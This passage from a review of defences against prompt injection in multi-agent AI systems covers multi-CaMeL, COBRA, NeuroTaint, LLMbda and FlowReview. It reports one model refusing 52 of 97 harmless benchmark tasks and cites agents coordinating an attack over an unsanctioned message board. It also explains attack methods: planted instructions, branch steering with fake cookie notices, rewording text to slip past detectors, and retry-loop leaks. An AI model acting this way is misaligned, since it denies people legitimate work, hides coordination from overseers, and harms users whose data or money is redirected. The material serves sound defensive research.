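- If B has a parent P, the first part provides an instruction q that makes B call T and return the result. The second part, with B as both X and Y, provides an instruction that makes P call B(q) and then give B a new instruction that depends on its first answer.

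In both cases a planner writes its program from an instruction that depends on untrusted data, so the system's plan depends on untrusted data too.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. Its second part comes close to presupposing the failure itself, which is that one agent can put a tool's output into another agent's instructions. That is realistic for agents that accept any request in ordinary language and pass messages freely, but designers can build systems that don't.

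The proof also works only if "depends" means that untrusted text can enter the instruction itself. Suppose an orchestrator can only choose among ten fixed messages to its sub-agents. A tool's result could still determine which message it sends, so the sub-agent's instructions would depend on untrusted data in a weaker sense. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a violation, because all ten messages were already in the plan. Even under the stronger reading, the proof would establish only that some instruction exposes the system, not how often ordinary requests do.

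### The message and the variables

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy from Peters-Gill and colleagues, changes how one agent calls another. Normally the parent sends a single piece of text. In multi-CaMeL it sends a message and a set of named variables:

```
call_agent(message, variables)
```

The recipient's planner reads the message as its instructions. It can write a program that fetches a variable by name, but it can't read what the variable contains. The interpreter enforces two rules:

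- The message must not depend on the output of any tool.
- Values sent as variables keep their records of where they came from and who may read them.

The rule about messages is enough for control-flow integrity. The plan of the agent at the top depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Every message in that plan therefore depends only on trusted information, and so does the plan that each recipient writes from its message. Replacing every call to an agent with that agent's plan, level by level down the tree, produces one plan for the whole system. (In practice CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies, so the current software doesn't enforce the rule perfectly.)

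Preserving the records lets the notification agent's interpreter enforce data policies. If the applicants' details are confidential, the interpreter can refuse to send them to someone who isn't allowed to read them.

In the job-applicant task, the orchestrator would ask the notification agent to send the contents of a variable to Julie on Slack, and the variable would hold the summary. The notification agent's planner would write a program with one action. The planted request would still appear in the Slack message to Julie, but no planner would have read it.

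The rule about messages is stricter than it has to be, because it covers trustworthy tools as well as untrustworthy ones. Even if the orchestrator looks up a colleague's name in the company's own directory, it has to send the name as a variable.

Multi-CaMeL combines a source rule with a use rule. A value's source determines which channel it travels in, and the channel determines what the recipient may do with it. Only text in the message can become an instruction. A variable can serve as a tool argument, input to the quarantined model, or a condition that the program tests.

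These permitted uses are still broad. Suppose an employee asks an orchestrator to have the supplier's invoice paid. The mail-reading agent's answer reaches the payments agent as a variable, so nothing in the email can add a transfer to the plan. But the plan already contains a transfer, which can take the payee's account number from that variable. Without a data policy, multi-CaMeL would send the 8,200 euros to the false account. The separate channels keep data from being used as instructions, but they don't distinguish quoting an account number from paying into it. That requires a policy on the payee field, which the payments agent's interpreter can apply because the account number keeps its label when it passes between agents.

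### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark for groups of agents. They divided the tools in each of its four environments among two to four specialized agents and put an orchestrator in charge. In the banking environment, for example, separate agents handle transactions, files and account details. The change did not make the tasks harder, since unprotected agents completed an average of 71.7% of them, compared with 71.0% in the original.

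Pairing each user task with each of the attacker's goals in the same environment gives 949 cases. The researchers ran all of them with five models and three levels of protection. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
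| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The percentages in the middle column correspond to about five successful attacks on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which involved boundary laundering. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the explanation of the failure than for multi-CaMeL's practical advantage, which is based on about nine successful attacks out of 4,745.

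*OMNI-LEAK* calculates that an attack that works only once in 500 attempts could still leak sensitive data from a company of 100 people within five days. One in 500 is 0.2%, the average attack success rate in MultiAgentDojo when each agent runs CaMeL. However, that average covers only requests that expose an agent to a planted instruction, and most requests in a real company presumably don't.

The benchmark's attacks may also be too weak to test these defences, since none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. The researchers ran all their experiments without data policies, so the results don't show how well multi-CaMeL would prevent an attacker from changing the payee of a transfer the user requested.

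### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers measured how much the protection reduced performance on MultiAgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for industrial equipment maintenance. In one AssetOpsBench task, the user asks for a list of the sensors on a chiller that could reveal an overheating compressor. An orchestrator divides the work among four other agents, and a language model judges the result. The researchers used 112 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the other 29 required data that didn't exist.

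CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so the researchers also added the exact format of the output to every tool's description. These are the percentages of tasks completed with no attack:

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
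| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

On AssetOpsBench, giving each agent CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the additional drop modest and note that the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap for every model. But the change varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, while Flash Lite gained 6. Overlapping intervals also don't rule out a real difference. If GPT-4.1's two results came from separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

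The total loss in task performance under multi-CaMeL includes the loss from CaMeL itself. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. With several agents, the loss was much larger for some models. GPT-4.1, for example, completed less than a third as many MultiAgentDojo tasks under multi-CaMeL as it did unprotected. The strongest models generally lost less, but GPT-5.5 still dropped about 21 points on MultiAgentDojo, even though the attacks had never worked on it. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks there, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its results are hard to interpret. On the other 45 tasks, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

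Most of the failures occurred because the planner fixed its plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's result shows that the task needs an extra step. An ordinary agent can add the step, but a CaMeL agent can take it only if the plan already allows for it.

A run with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows another effect of planning without seeing the data. The user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites, one of which contained a planted instruction. With CaMeL in each agent, the orchestrator pasted the website's text into its instructions to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person. In a multi-CaMeL run of the same task, with a different planted instruction, the attack failed and both people received feedback. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, but the orchestrator's planner had written the feedback, including praise for one site's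 clean design, into its program before any agent had opened either site.

CaMeL agents can also accept the wrong data without noticing. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or the dates in its instructions, so it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The parent's program didn't check for this and used the data as if it were correct. No attacker was involved, and a record that the data came from the right agent wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

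### Steering an agent between planned branches

Even with control-flow integrity, untrusted data can decide which branch of a plan runs. For example, a fake invoice can lead the quarantined model to wrongly answer yes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. An agent steered this way would fail Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test, because removing the fake invoice would change what the agent does.

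Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there, such as a login page or a request to accept cookies. Its programs averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

An attacker can target any such branch. In one test attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The program already includes a step for finding and clicking cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Checking the page's underlying code caught only some of the fakes. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels fooled the quarantined model, and a second model that checked its answers missed the manipulation.

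This means that reducing one of CaMeL's weaknesses worsens another. A planner can prevent many of the failures seen in AssetOpsBench by preparing for more situations, but each extra branch adds another path that untrusted data can trigger.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that limits what each branch of an agent's plan may do. A trusted model writes the branching plan and then attaches constraints to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted data. The constraints cover which websites the branch may contact, which tools it may use and what values it may send. If the plan needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorized source has provided, COBRA asks the user for it in advance. A click could open a tab or confirm a bank transfer, so COBRA checks the network request that the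 click produces instead of the click itself.

The researchers tested COBRA on 101 tasks, including bank transfers and changes to patients' doses. Branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of attacks on an ordinary agent and 89.5% of attacks on a dual-model agent without constraints. It never succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on harmless tasks. The comparison is uneven because only 74 of the 199 attack cases could run on the unprotected agents. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the constraints in force, so the zero success rate doesn't cover harm that the constraints allow. Untrusted data can still select a branch in COBRA, as long as the resulting action stays within that branch's limits.

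### Agents outside the tree

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees of agents, in which every agent has one parent and information moves through calls and answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to agents with several parents if each parent's call started a fresh conversation. If the agent remembered earlier conversations, untrusted text from one parent's task could reach its planner during another parent's task.

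Systems in which agents exchange messages as equals or share a memory are harder to cover. They may have no top agent whose user supplies the trusted request, and no clear point at which to separate instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to every route by which one agent can influence another, so that information never becomes more trusted merely by passing between agents. They leave the proof for these systems to future work.

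The guarantee also requires every agent in the tree to run the multi-CaMeL interpreter. A company can arrange that for its own agents, but under A2A another firm's agent doesn't reveal how it works.

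## NeuroTaint and LLMbda: finding out whether a model used an input

Suppose the payments agent has read ten suppliers' emails and a message from the finance director, and it proposes a transfer. The gate can enforce a use rule such as "no email may decide a payment" only if it can detect whether one of those emails affected the decision. The transfer itself doesn't show this, because a language model computes each word of its output from all the text in its context, so any of the eleven messages could have affected the decision.

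*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that all eleven did, which leads to label creep. Finer labels don't solve the problem. An agent that browses the web could label each passage with the site it came from, but once the model has read passages from two sites, its next answer might depend on both.

NeuroTaint estimates which inputs mattered, accepting some mistakes. LLMbda keeps the cautious assumption and proves what follows from it.

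### How NeuroTaint traces an input

Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a program that reads the log of an agent's finished work. It looks for paths from untrusted sources, such as web searches, to actions with consequences, such as sending an email. The company lists which tools count as sources and which as consequential actions. For each consequential action, NeuroTaint runs a series of tests, starting with the cheapest:

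1. **Exact copying.** NeuroTaint adds a random code to the text that a source returns. If the code turns up in the action, the agent copied it from there.
2. **Partial copying.** It finds the longest sequence that the source and the action share, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
3. **Rewritten meaning.** A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. The similarity score normally has to reach 0.60.
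4. **A buried passage.** One planted paragraph hardly changes the numbers for a long web page, so NeuroTaint also splits the page into short chunks and compares each with the action.
5. **Influence without content.** If none of these tests finds a match, NeuroTaint replaces the source's text in the log with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". It then asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

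The last test is for cases like the supplier's urgent email, which can set off a transfer without supplying any of its details. (The example in *Ghost in the Agent* is less clear-cut. A poisoned search result tells an agent to send its findings to a certain web address, and the address appears in the agent's action, so a text match might catch it.)

NeuroTaint also follows data through an agent's memory. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast in a note, and three days later a user asks it for an operations report. NeuroTaint stores the forecast's label with the note and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note. Retrieving the note doesn't raise an alarm. NeuroTaint runs its tests when the agent writes the report, and finds the forecast in the report.

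The fifth test is the weakest of these methods because the language model only predicts what the agent would have done. The model also generates its own confidence estimate for the prediction, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability.

### The results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios in each of 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the 400 scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences a consequential action. In the other 200 it doesn't, although a source and an action may both appear. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority verdict. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline based on Fides:

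| | NeuroTaint | Fides baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real flows found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (a combined score for precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint's advantage was largest for flows that crossed from one session or agent to another. It found 28 of those 30 flows, and the baseline found 5. Where an input influenced an action but none of the input's content appeared in the action, NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 flows and the baseline found 17.

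These numbers don't show that NeuroTaint protects an agent better than Fides would. The Fides baseline had a lower F1 than the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging all 400 scenarios, and it raised no alarms in four of the frameworks. The test also scored Fides as a detector, although its designers built it to block actions. Once an agent has read an untrusted web page, the original Fides policy blocks consequential actions without checking whether the page caused them.

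NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of information flows. Their F1 scores were 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the agent's output covers the same subject as an untrusted source but doesn't come from it. If an agent wrote a report on steel prices from the company's own data, NeuroTaint could therefore flag it because a supplier had also emailed about steel prices. The researchers raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these are the policies for the scenarios without a real flow, the higher threshold would have helped NeuroTaint avoid false alarms there, but a company auditing real logs wouldn't know where to apply it.

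### What an audit can do after the action

NeuroTaint runs after the agent has finished, so it doesn't block anything. If the supplier's email led to a transfer, the money has gone by the time the audit finds the connection. Staff can still use the audit to identify which email was responsible, then delete a poisoned note before the agent reads it again or put a gate in front of a tool that lacked one. NeuroTaint adds only about a quarter of a second per run.

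If NeuroTaint were used as a gate, it would also let some real flows through. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows, including seven in which the agent had paraphrased the content over several steps. Since the software is open source, an attacker could keep rewording a message until it fell below NeuroTaint's thresholds.

A real flow isn't always harmful. Cai and colleagues gave the 203 flagged scenarios to a second model, told it to assume the flow had happened, and asked only whether a security filter should block the action. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, dismissed all 16 false alarms but let through 8 of the 187 real flows. Enforcing a use rule requires judging both whether the input influenced the action and whether the rule allows that influence.

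### Removing a message and running the agent again

A more direct way to measure influence is to remove or change an input, run the agent again many times, and see how often its actions change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes this as a research direction.

Suppose the payments agent makes a transfer in 90 of 100 runs when the supplier's message is present, and in 15 of 100 when it isn't. The estimated effect is

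0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75

so the message makes a transfer 75 percentage points more likely. These figures also say something about a single transfer. If they are exact, at most 15 of the 90 transfers would have happened anyway. The message was therefore necessary for at least 75 of the 90, or 83%. The company can be fairly confident that the message caused a particular transfer, but it can't be certain.

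The estimate also covers only one email, and noninterference has to hold for every possible email. A different wording might have a much larger effect, and an attacker can search for one. Even for the same email, a limited number of runs can miss rare behaviour. If the agent made no transfers in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, and an attacker may be able to send hundreds of emails.

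Removing one message at a time can also hide influence. If two emails ask for the same payment and either alone would persuade the agent, removing one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. NeuroTaint's fifth test has this weakness too, because it replaces one source at a time.

The larger difficulty for a use rule is that the effect doesn't show how the agent used the message. A genuine invoice should make payment more likely, and the effect could be 75 points whether the agent treated the email as a request for payment or mistook it for an approval. To tell these apart, the company would have to change something else. For example, it could keep the email and delete the approval from its records. If the agent still paid, it didn't need the approval.

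### Graded labels and the inside of the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, which record how much information an output carries about each input. One standard measure is mutual information, which here is the average number of bits that someone learns about whether the message was present by seeing whether the agent paid. The rates of 90% and 15% give 0.46 bits if the message is present in half of all runs, but only 0.02 bits if it is present in one run in a hundred.

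The message has the same effect on the agent in both cases, but the average is lower when the message is rare. A policy that ignored anything below 0.1 bits would therefore miss a rare attack that usually works.

The paper's remaining suggestion is to study the model's internals closely enough to build a simpler approximation of it, and to track labels through that. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more modest approach. Its system, AttnLocate, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each piece of text contributes as the model writes its answer. A small neural network learns to find the passage that guided a tool call. AttnLocate then looks up who supplied the passage and checks whether that source has enough authority for the action.

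This is close to what a use rule needs, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have. AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If 10 of every 1,000 calls followed a planted instruction, those rates would produce about 9 correct alarms and 66 false ones.

### A branch that doesn't run

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, avoid estimating influence. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of the program carries the labels forward. Part of their motivation was a leak they found in CaMeL's interpreter, of a kind that researchers first described in the 1970s. A two-line program shows the problem:

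```
pay = True
if email_disputes_invoice: pay = False
```

Suppose the email is untrusted, and the system updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it.

| What the email says | Final value of `pay` | Label of `pay` |
|---|---|---|
| It disputes the invoice | False | Untrusted |
| It doesn't dispute the invoice | True | Trusted |

In the second case, `pay` is still true because of what the email says, but its label is wrong because the assignment that would have changed the label never ran. A gate that accepts only trusted decisions would allow the payment, even though the email's author determined the decision.

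The standard remedy is to forbid a program from changing anything labelled trusted after it has branched on untrusted data. Under this rule, the program halts if the email disputes the invoice and otherwise finishes with a trusted "True". The email's author can still affect whether the program finishes but can't choose between two trusted answers. A programmer who needs both answers can label `pay` untrusted from the start, but the gate then blocks the payment whichever answer it gets.

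### Labelled conversations

Variables in LLMbda keep their original values, but the conversation with the model changes as the program adds messages. The conversation therefore has its own label, which combines the labels of everything the program has sent. The model's answer gets the same label, and if the answer is code, the code runs under that label too, so an attacker who takes over the answer can't make it trusted.

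In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model that x is false. Then, if a secret is true, it sends a message changing x to true. Finally, it asks for the value of x. The interpreter stops at the conditional message because anyone who saw the later answer would learn the secret.

A program can also copy a conversation, work in the copy and discard it, or clear the conversation's history. A programmer can use these operations to build a quarantined model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and asking about the email there. The email never enters the main conversation, and the answer comes back with an untrusted label. Fides and CaMeL build in this separation, while LLMbda makes it optional.

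### Noninterference when the model answers at random

Goguen and Meseguer's definition requires the same output with and without the untrusted input. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Garby and colleagues compare probabilities instead. They also allow for programs that never finish, and call their property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

Take two runs that start with different emails but are otherwise the same, and consider only the results labelled trusted. Let μ(q) be the probability of result q with one email, and ν(q) its probability with the other. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs produce no result. The property holds if there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

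μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q

The smallest possible ω takes the larger of μ(q) and ν(q) for each result, so it is enough to check whether those larger values add up to more than 1. Suppose the trusted result is either "pay" or "hold", and compare email A with two possible outcomes for email B:

| | Pay | Hold | No result | Sum of the larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
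| Email B, some runs stop | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 |
| Email B, every run finishes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

The property holds when some runs stop before finishing, because those runs could account for the whole difference. If they had finished in the right proportions, both emails would have led to payment 70% of the time. When every run finishes, the difference must mean that the email influenced a result labelled trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that this can't happen in any LLMbda program that doesn't use endorsement, even if the model writes part of the program as it runs.

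They also prove that the two sets of results can differ by at most the average of the two probabilities of getting no result. Here the limit is (0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.15. A program that often stops can therefore still reveal a lot, especially if something keeps restarting it. CaMeL has a retry loop outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and Garby and colleagues show that repeated attempts could leak a whole secret one bit at a time.

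### What the proofs cover

Garby and colleagues wrote the language's rules, the theorems and the interpreter in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. They also proved that the interpreter, which runs the agent and calls the model, follows those rules. The theorems therefore apply to the software in use as well as to the rules.

A separate theorem guarantees that endorsing untrusted data can't release confidential data, whatever the attacker writes, though the endorsement may still be a mistake.

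The proofs leave out some of what a real agent depends on. They treat the network call to the language model as a function that returns some answer, and the theorem about the interpreter assumes the model's answers follow fixed probabilities for each conversation. The formal model places all tools and data sources inside the program, although a real bank or mail server changes on its own. It compares only final results, so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from how long a run takes. Developers still have to label each source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

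To test the language, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori tries out its plan on invented tool results before it touches real data, so an attacker's text can't influence the plan through an error message. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 67% for CaMeL without its policies and 38% with them. These figures come from 16 tasks, so they are imprecise. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may endorse data. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori's score fell from 75% to 62.5% without endorsement.

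Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. About two thirds of the attacks needed an action that the agent's plan would never have contained, so they barely test the label checks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan endorsed the file, and the agent paid the attacker. The proofs don't rule this out, because the program had explicit permission to trust the file. In the invoice example, the company would make the same mistake if it endorsed the supplier's whole email just to use the amount.

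### Refusals and hidden channels

When a gate refuses an action, the refusal can itself give the agent information. For example, an agent refused access to a record may learn that the record exists. Ordinary label tracking misses this because the tool returned no data to label. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) proposes recording refusals alongside the agent's other actions and treating its next action as possibly influenced by them. This will sometimes flag harmless actions, because nobody can see whether the refusal affected the model's reasoning.

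A company could reveal less by giving the same short refusal every time, but an honest agent would then lose information that can help it recover, such as the real records that Zhu and colleagues showed their models.

All of these methods also miss influence that travels through a channel the monitor doesn't cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one such channel, an unsanctioned message board on which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face.

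## FlowReview: permission for one use of a record assembled by several agents

A monitor that covers every channel can still miss a violation if it checks one message at a time. Suppose one agent contributes the number 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. The company lets its agents send the code to the site manager but not to the customer who asked for it. A filter that looks for access codes passes the first two messages because neither contains one. If nothing checks what the third agent is about to send, the customer gets the code.

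*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the joined code to introduce FlowReview, which checks a proposed action against everything the agents have contributed to it. Tallam calls the underlying problem aggregation inference. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied a version in which someone questions several agents and combines their harmless answers to work out a sensitive fact, such as a person's health status.

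Labels don't automatically solve this, because under Denning's join rule a customer who may see both 12 and 34 may also see 1234. The company could label both halves as strictly as the whole code, but it would have to know in advance which numbers are halves of codes, and the labels would restrict those numbers in every other use.

### Three steps and five fields

FlowReview treats the code as a governed object, which means a value or record that agents may use only with permission. Developers register each governed object before the agents start work, along with a way to recognize it. FlowReview then takes three steps:

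1. It identifies the object. For a piece of text such as the code, a program called a reader looks for the registered value in the action that an agent proposes. For a record with many fields, the reader combines the fields from all the agents' messages and compares the result with the registered record.
2. It decides whether the company's policy allows this use. In one version, a separate language model receives the policy and the proposed action, and either returns the action unchanged or selects nothing. This model doesn't see what the other agents' messages claim about permission.
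3. It enforces the decision. A gate compares the selected action with the registered permission and carries it out only if they match.

Each permission applies to one combination of five things:

- the object, here the code 1234;
- the operation, such as sending a message;
- the destination, such as the site manager;
- the acting principal, meaning the party that has permission to act;
- the version of the policy.

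Permission to send the code to the site manager therefore doesn't let an agent store it or send it to the customer. In the notation U(source, use, argument, conditions), the permission's operation is the use, its object and destination are part of the argument, and its principal and policy version are conditions. None of these five fields records which agents supplied the pieces.

The source still matters for permission, which FlowReview accepts only from the company's own policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this by planting a false claim that an action was allowed. Changing the real policy from "deny" to "allow" raised the rate at which the action went ahead by 88 percentage points. The planted claim raised it by less than 2 points when the policy allowed the action, and made no difference when the policy denied it.

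The gate requires an exact match, so it can reject an agent's action even when the agent interprets the policy correctly. In one run, an agent correctly reported that an action was allowed, but the gate rejected the action because the agent had typed an extra full stop in the object's reference. The separate model in step 2 avoided this error by returning an earlier, correct version of the action unchanged.

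The policy version matters when the company changes a permission during a task. In one test, agents that relied on a saved copy of the old policy broke the new one in 120 of 240 trials. When agents reread the policy first, only one trial had an error, and they completed all 120 actions that the new policy allowed. A gate that also checked the version prevented that error but blocked 37 of the 120 allowed actions.

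### Scoring a refusal and a permitted use together

A system that blocked everything would never leak the code. A test that counted only leaks would give it a perfect score, although the site manager would never get the code either. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair each prohibited use with an authorized use that the task requires, and call this authorization-paired evaluation. For each pair, D is 1 if the prohibited use happens and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the authorized use is completed and 0 if it isn't. The score is

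C = (1 − D)A

| System | D | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 | (1 − 0) × 0 = 0 |
| Allows everything | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 |
| Blocks only the prohibited use | 0 | 1 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 |

FlowReview calculates C for each pair before averaging. To see why, suppose a system blocks everything in half the pairs and allows everything in the other half. The averages of D and A are both 0.5, and putting those averages into the formula would give 0.25, even though the system got no pair right.

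A pair can be two runs with the same object and opposite policies, or two similar objects with opposite permissions in one run. Either way, a gate can score only if it receives information that differs between the two uses.

A model's refusal can also result from the answer format rather than from missing authorization. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that keeps an action fixed and changes only the evidence that somebody authorized it. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund while its delegated authority is active, but not after someone revokes it. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reviewed 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests using two answer formats. It allowed none of the forbidden requests in either format, but it allowed 71 of the lawful requests in one and only 10 in the other.

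The software often couldn't read the model's answers in the worse format, and it blocked any request without a readable answer. It blocked 58 of the 80 forbidden requests for that reason, and the model itself denied only the other 22. Anyone who counted only the forbidden actions that went through would have rated the two formats equally safe.

Adding reviewers can have a similar drawback. On a separate set of requests, Jing and colleagues found that a second reviewer corrected the first reviewer's only wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had approved.

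### Reviewing the pieces together

For the main FlowReview experiment, Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios with invented values and records. They divided each governed object into pieces and confirmed that no single piece would reveal it to the reader. For each proposed action, they changed only whether the reader saw the pieces separately or together.

In one example, agents prepare a customer-support handoff using an incident record with 16 fields. Three agents hold six, five and five of the fields, and a coordinator proposes sending the record to the support team. No single message contains the complete record, so a reader has to combine the messages, rather than check them one at a time, to find all 16 fields and confirm that they form the registered record. The gate can then apply the record's permission.

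These are the totals for the main experiment:

| | Pieces reviewed separately | Pieces reviewed together |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses that went ahead | 413 of 480 | 0 of 480 |
| Authorized uses completed | 459 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

The average of C is therefore 95.6% for joint review. It can't exceed 14% for separate review, because at most 67 of the 480 prohibited uses did not go ahead.

The test's design largely explains the poor result for separate review. When the reader can't identify a governed object, FlowReview lets a correctly formatted proposal go ahead. The researchers made sure that no single piece identified the object, so separate review gave the gate no basis for blocking anything. A stricter rule could block every proposal with an unidentified object, but under separate review it would also have blocked the authorized uses.

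The experiment shows that the same gate can distinguish the two uses once it has the combined material. It can't measure how often agents divide up a secret in ordinary work, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about that.

### Two similar records with opposite permissions

Many filters for sensitive data look for categories such as access codes or medical details and treat everything in a category alike. In a test with one governed object per task, filtering by category worked as well as tying permission to the particular object. Both methods prevented every exact disclosure in 288 runs and completed 99.7% of authorized uses.

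The researchers then put two objects of the same kind and format into each task, one that the agents had to send and one that they were not allowed to send. Review by category didn't handle both correctly in any of 288 runs. When the reviewer knew both objects and their permissions, it succeeded in 282. Both values belong to the category of access codes, but the policy allows the agents to send only one of them.

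Zhang and colleagues also tested the system against attackers who knew how it worked and could revise their text up to 24 times, for example to describe the prohibited code as a harmless project name. When a model that had been told both permissions reviewed the drafts, the prohibited value got out in 2% to 3% of runs. When ordinary code then deleted that value before the draft went out, there were no leaks in 2,304 runs.

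That last result covers only exact copies. In another test, models wrote governed records in different forms, for example with the fields reversed or the text reworded. One reader looked for the original text, and another decoded the expected form. Across 40 combinations of model and form, the decoding reader let through fewer prohibited uses than the other reader in 22, more in 8 and the same number in 10.

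The decoding reader did worse in some cases because models didn't always produce the form it expected. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to reproduce a reworded record but wrote the original format all 12 times. The exact-match reader caught all 12 and the decoding reader, which expected rewording, caught none, so a company would need to run both.

### When all the data is present but the object isn't identified

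A reader has to establish that the pieces belong to the same record, which becomes harder as more agents hold pieces. In one set of 168 runs, Zhang and colleagues divided the 16-field record among 15 agents, with a sixteenth as coordinator. Every field was available in every run, but in 19 runs the information about where the pieces came from wasn't good enough to connect them to the registered object, and the prohibited use went ahead in all 19.

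When only 4 of the 16 agents held pieces and the others did background work, the reader identified the object in every run, so the number of agents alone didn't cause the failures. The model mattered too, since the all-Haiku 4.5 team accounted for 10 of the 19 failures.

Blocking unidentified objects would have prevented the 19 prohibited uses, but it would also have stopped the 19 matching authorized ones. The average of C is 149/168, or 88.7%, under either rule, because a pair scores zero whether both uses go ahead or neither does. The company must therefore decide which error is worse. It might block an unidentified record that could contain an access code but let an ordinary support note through.

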